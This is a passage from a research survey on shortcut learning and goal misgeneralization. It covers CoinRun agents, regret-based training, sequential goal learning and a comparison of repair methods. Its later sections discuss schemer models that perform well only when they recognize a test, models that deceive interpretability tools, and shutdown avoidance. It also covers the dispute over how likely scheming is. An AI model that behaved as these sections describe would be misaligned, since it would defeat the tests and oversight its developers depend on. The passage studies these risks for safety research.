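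Inoculation prompting, which two groups proposed in 2025, changes the instructions in the training data and leaves the answers as they are. Suppose a language model is learning to rate restaurant reviews from data in which every review that mentions the atmosphere is positive. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts, such as "Assume that reviews mentioning the atmosphere are positive", and leave it out when people use the model. With the instruction present, the model can already predict those answers, so training does less to make it follow the rule in general. Both groups reported that models trained this way showed less of the unwanted behavior once the instruction was removed. Developers still have to find the shortcut first, because the instruction has to name it.

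### A comparison with very few exceptions

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several repairs on nine versions of five image tasks. In eight of the versions, the training set had 800 images, with only eight in each rare group. They trained one biased network per version and used it for every method.

Two of the methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, remove a cue inside the network. They first find its direction in the representation, for example by subtracting the average for images without the cue from the average for images of the same class with it. P-ClArC then moves every image to the same position along that direction. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to it. Averaging the nine published results for each method gives:

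| Method | Mean accuracy over the groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| New output layer | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

All the methods except CFKD used correct group labels here, but the comparison still favored CFKD in other ways. A network trained on balanced data took the place of a human teacher, giving CFKD information that the other methods didn't have. The new output layer was trained on images that the biased network had usually already memorized, although the method's inventors recommend held-out images. Group DRO started from the biased network instead of training from scratch. Both authors had also worked on earlier CFKD papers. The results support generating new exceptions when real ones are very scarce, but they don't overturn the good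 results of simpler methods on larger datasets.

Delzer and Bender then replaced the correct group labels with ones from SpRAy, but could obtain usable labels for only five of the nine versions. SpRAy was almost perfect when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. When the cue was a bolder watermark, only 20 percent of the unsmiling faces SpRAy assigned to the bold group belonged there. Automatic clustering rarely worked, so the researchers drew the cluster boundaries by hand, already knowing which cue they were looking for. With these labels, RR-ClArC scored 68.8 percent on images of ovarian follicles, lower than the uncorrected network's 72.5 percent.

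Some of SpRAy's apparent failures may have been discoveries of unknown shortcuts. In portraits where the intended cue was gender, it often grouped them by background color, and in tissue images it picked out a few with a black bar across them. The black bar appeared in only one class, so it could have been an unplanned shortcut. The researchers had no labels to check this against.

Choosing among corrected networks was also unreliable. Most validation sets had only two images from each rare group, so the measured accuracy for a rare group could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. CFKD avoids this by tracking how often the teacher agrees that an edit changed the correct label. But on one version of the tissue images, its mean accuracy stayed at 75.4 percent and its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1 to 36.2 percent. The edited images looked plausible to the researchers, who are not pathologists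 and could not work out what had gone wrong.

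## Shortcut learning as a model of goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays capable after a distribution shift but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though its training correctly rewarded the intended goal. A classifier that uses a shortcut gives a wrong answer, but an agent that makes the same mistake can competently carry out a long series of actions toward the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and pointed out the resemblance to shortcuts. If the resemblance is close, the much larger body of work on shortcuts can help predict which goals agents will learn.

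### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018). A character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent has to learn general skills instead of memorizing one route. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

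In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022; a different Shah from the stacked-image study) repeated the experiment with ten training runs. Their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it had mostly been hitting the coin by accident while moving right.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often, and more randomization helped further. In the repeat experiment, placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to seek it everywhere. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports success without moving the coin in any rewarded level. Its agent continued to learn on levels with moved coins but received no information about reward there. Like DivDis, the method needs unlabeled examples from the new setting.

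The game also makes it easy to separate goal misgeneralization from two other failures:

| Failure | What happens in CoinRun | Score on the training reward after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of capability | The agent gets stuck or runs into a monster | low |
| Goal misgeneralization | The agent passes the coin and reaches the right end | low |
| Wrongly specified reward | The designers want the coin but reward reaching the right end, and the agent goes there | high |

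Langosco and colleagues tell the two low-scoring failures apart by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, that it was pursuing some goal or that it was following a rule with no goal. In a small grid world, one policy went to the place where its target had been in training. The negative log probability of its path was 14.1 assuming a goal and 30 assuming none. A lower number means a more probable path, so the goal explains the path far better. For a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favors the explanation without a goal. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

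Shah, Varma and colleagues use a broader definition that applies to any learning system. Under it, goal misgeneralization occurs when a model is capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would make it do the task well, but its behavior fits some other goal. The model need not represent that goal internally. They therefore classify shortcuts in image recognition as goal misgeneralization, including the one learned by Zech and colleagues' pneumonia detector, whose unintended goal was to detect the hospital.

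### From shortcuts to goals

Calling both failures by one name does not establish that evidence about classifiers carries over to capable agents. That inference depends on an argument with these premises:

1. Training rewards several goals equally, or nearly so.
2. Training selects among them by how easy they are to learn, not by what the designers intended.
3. The selected goal then directs competent behavior after a distribution shift.

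When training does not distinguish between two goals, the intended goal is underspecified. The researchers who used CoinRun created this ambiguity deliberately, and Shah, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that such examples are little evidence of how often the failure occurs in practice. They also describe a case that nobody had designed to produce the failure. An agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and in training it often had a partner that knew the order, so it learned to follow the partner. When researchers substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than a policy that moved at random.

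An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal only roughly matches the intended one during training. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and it went to the corner even when they moved the cheese. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training. The agent continued to rely on location until that region was quite large.

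The evidence on ease of learning is less direct. Running to the right doesn't require recognizing a coin, so it is plausibly easier to learn. A goal can also be easier to learn because the agent achieves it more often. In one task, an agent was rewarded for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Collecting keys gives an agent more frequent successes than opening chests, and in training it nearly always led to a reward.

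However, these explanations come after the result, when researchers can label whichever goal the agent learned as the easy one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Nothing in the training levels indicated whether the agent would follow color or shape.

There is good evidence that agents keep their skills after the distribution shift, at least in games. In the web-search experiments of Yang and colleagues, the agent seemed to associate a cue with a tool only after it had learned to use the tool well, which suggests that competence may be a precondition for some shortcuts. But the agent's goal can be a mix of the intended goal and a proxy. Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields as protection, in 25-step episodes.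 Monsters were almost always present throughout these episodes. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes, but it still collected some apples.

### Training against the largest regret

If the failure depends on a near tie, designers can try to break the tie by training more on levels where the goals conflict. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a way to do this without knowing the unintended goal in advance. A policy's regret on a level is the best reward any policy could expect there minus the reward this one expects. If V(π, θ) is the expected reward of policy π on level θ, the aim is to

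minimize over π: max over θ of [best possible V on θ − V(π, θ)]

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 percent of training mazes, and finding it gives a reward of 1. An agent that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average could produce this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that when the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the training procedure's margin of error, some policy within that margin fully pursues the wrong goal when deployed. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy.

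An opponent who picks levels to maximize regret would show the corner agent only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where its regret can be as high as 1. A policy that observes the whole level can be optimal on every level, so the minimax regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum is therefore guaranteed a regret of at most ε on each level and on any mixture of levels. Minimax regret optimization is distributionally robust optimization with regret in place of loss, so the opponent doesn't favor levels just because they are hard for every policy.

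The guarantee assumes that the training system can produce the levels where the goals conflict, and that the reward is correct on them. It covers only shifts within the set of levels the opponent can choose from.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in three grid worlds: one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of the keys and chests task. When trained on a fixed mixture of levels, agents pursued the wrong goal unless at least about 10 percent of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal, or about 1 percent in the dish task. The 2 percent that sufficed in CoinRun therefore seems less likely to be a general rule. They then tried methods in which an adversary stores and replays levels with high estimated regret. In the corner task, all of these methods produced agents that sought the cheese when only 1 percent of the levels distinguished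 the goals.

The strongest adversary could also edit levels, and an algorithm calculated the best possible score on each one exactly. This adversary worked in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one in 100,000. In practice nobody has that algorithm, so the adversary must estimate the best possible score from the best result so far. On keys and chests this estimate was too low, because agents seldom did well by chance where chests were scarce, and the level-editing adversary then did worse than ordinary training. With no distinguishing levels, the level-editing adversary succeeded only if its edits could create some. The experiments support the theory, but the guaranteed protection depends on the adversary finding and recognizing the important levels.

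### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers usually train AI systems in several stages, so a system's goal may depend on more than the reward used in the latest stage. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in a maze. Twelve agents had one goal throughout, and the others had a second training stage, usually with a different goal. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of them in colors and shapes that no agent had seen.

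Nothing in training required the agents to have orderly preferences among these objects. To find out whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(agent reaches A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the choice more than color, the opposite of the yellow gem result, so neither feature is easier for agents in general. After the second stage, agents often still preferred features that had been rewarded in the first.

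Brown and Young explain this with a method called latent policy gradients. It gives each feature a value, adds up the values of an object's features, and assumes that training adjusts them until the goal object reaches a fixed total. Suppose that total is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn:

| Feature | After training on a red cross | After further training on a red diamond |
|---|---|---|
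| Red | 2 | 3 |
| Cross | 2 | 2 |
| Diamond | 0 | 1 |

At the start of the second stage, a red diamond is already worth 2 because it is red, so red and diamond each need to rise by only 1. The diamond shape ends up with a value of 1, whereas training on the red diamond alone would have given it 2. The familiar feature gets stronger and reduces how much the agent learns about the new one, much as in gradient starvation. In this simplified version, the agent would prefer a red cross, worth 5, to the red diamond it was last trained on.

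The full method allows features to differ in how quickly agents learn them, and training on one feature to affect another. Brown and Young used it to model 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects, with 57 fitted parameters. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two. That prediction supports selection by ease of learning better than explanations made after the fact do. But a variant that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. All the agents used one kind of network and one training algorithm, with a single run for each sequence of goals, and the method assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values.

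### Where an agent may differ from a classifier

A wolf detector that relies on snow does not seek out snow, so one could object that calling its error a goal merely redescribes the error. The broad definition accepts this, since it requires only that behavior fit a goal. That is enough to explain why the CoinRun agent ends up in the wrong place, but not to support the more serious concern that a capable agent would find new means to an unintended end, such as preventing people from switching it off. Neither the image classifiers nor the CoinRun agent had to invent such means.

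Even the CoinRun agent's goal is hard to identify, because its actor, which chose the moves, and its critic, which estimated future reward, had learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic's estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The orderly preferences in Brown and Young's mazes are still some evidence that a trained agent can act as if it had stable values, although they concern only which of two objects it reaches.

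An agent may also represent the intended goal and not act on it. The agent that followed its misleading partner received its own past rewards as an input, so it had the information to notice the mistake. Shah, Varma and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned to book restaurants before the pandemic. It might know that its user now prefers video calls and still try to persuade her to eat out. Something similar happens in shortcut learning, where image networks often contain the intended feature without using it. Refitting the output layer can correct these networks, but nobody has shown that an agent's goal is stored in one replaceable layer.

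Such knowledge might also help with detection. If a model encodes the fact that an action is unwanted, tools that examine its internal computation could find this and training could penalize it. Shah, Varma and colleagues add that such training might produce a model that deceives those tools as well.

A deeper problem with stress tests is that a model could pass them only because it recognizes them and expects its developers to retrain it or shut it down if it fails. Stress tests work on BERT because it processes a test sentence like any other. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Editing a background or moving a coin would not expose a schemer, because the schemer would give the intended response whenever it thought it was being tested.

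Carlsmith is making an argument about future systems and does not measure existing ones. He suggests three ways to make scheming harder: putting models under more time pressure, making them reason in text that people can read, and making real opportunities to escape harder to distinguish from traps. Tests still work on models that misgeneralize without understanding that they are in training, as the CoinRun agent did. But a good test result is weaker evidence about a model that can recognize a test than about an image classifier.

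A more hopeful objection is that the intended goal may be the easiest one for a language model to learn. The CoinRun agent learned from pixels and rewards alone, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want before it is trained to be helpful. A commenter on a 2024 essay about scheming points out that assistants follow instructions in languages that their instruction training did not cover.

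Prior knowledge doesn't guarantee that a model learns the right goal, though. Shah, Varma and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before doing a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, it still asked questions such as "What's 6?", although the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all values were known. The examples overrode this explicit instruction, but newer models may well avoid the mistake. In a second case, a model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless gave advice on shoplifting. The cause may have been a wrongly specified reward, since the people rating its answers had been told to put helpfulness first.

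### The dispute over counting goals

Even if training picks an unintended goal, such as running to the right, that goal need not be harmful. One argument for expecting harmful goals relies on their number. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a 2026 blog post, describes the general pattern: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In Carlsmith's version, a very wide variety of goals would lead a model to scheme, and so to do well in training, while a well-behaved model that does equally well must have much more specific goals.

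Belrose and Pope reject this in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the 2024 AI Optimists blog essay mentioned above. They construct a parallel argument with a false conclusion, in which a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible sums, and almost every function that fits the 992 examples gets most of the others wrong. Counting would therefore predict that the network fails on new sums, but it generalizes. Training can also reach bad solutions. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that fit their training data perfectly but did no better than chance on held-out data, and the parameters of these networks were often close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training evidently does not draw at random from all the solutions that fit the data.

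This refutes any argument that gives every function or goal the same probability. It is less successful against the possibility of unintended goals, because the networks in the example generalize to new data from the training distribution, as networks that rely on shortcuts also do. Belrose and Pope also cite the finding of Miller and colleagues that i.i.d. accuracy predicts accuracy under many distribution shifts, but Salaudeen and colleagues object that many shortcuts still work on the usual benchmarks.

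Several replies below the essay defend a weighted count, in which simpler goals get more probability. Suppose a goal that takes b bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−b), the intended goal takes 20 bits, and 1,000 harmful goals take 25 bits each. The harmful goals together weigh about 31 times as much as the intended one, but they would weigh only about 3 percent as much if they took 35 bits each. The result depends on both the number of goals and their complexity, and nobody has measured either for a real network. Maier and colleagues also combine the two considerations, arguing that a model generalizes correctly if its biases match the structure of the world, but that some inputs will still mislead it even as models and datasets grow.

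CoinRun illustrates the disagreement. One commenter notes that countless strange goals would fit the few levels with randomly placed coins, yet the agent learned to seek the coin, which supports Belrose and Pope. Another reply is that a schemer would do well on those levels whatever its goal, so adding them would not select against that goal. This objection applies only to models that can form such a plan, and the CoinRun agent could not.

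Belrose and Pope doubt that trained networks will contain goals that exist separately from their behavior. In their view, a goal is a summary of learned habits, and training only has to produce the right behavior in situations the system is likely to meet. The number of possible inner goals would then be irrelevant. However, a distribution shift puts the system in a situation that training did not cover well. They also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer would have to change its behavior sharply in response to a subtle sign that it could escape.

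Carlsmith thinks schemers' goals could be simpler in some sense, but he gives this little independent weight and guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs it. He also doubts that doing well in training would reliably protect a model's goals from further change. Without that protection, a model would lose much of its reason to scheme. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for a model that already has coherent goals, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than people. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. The estimates may differ partly because theirs does not assume such a model.
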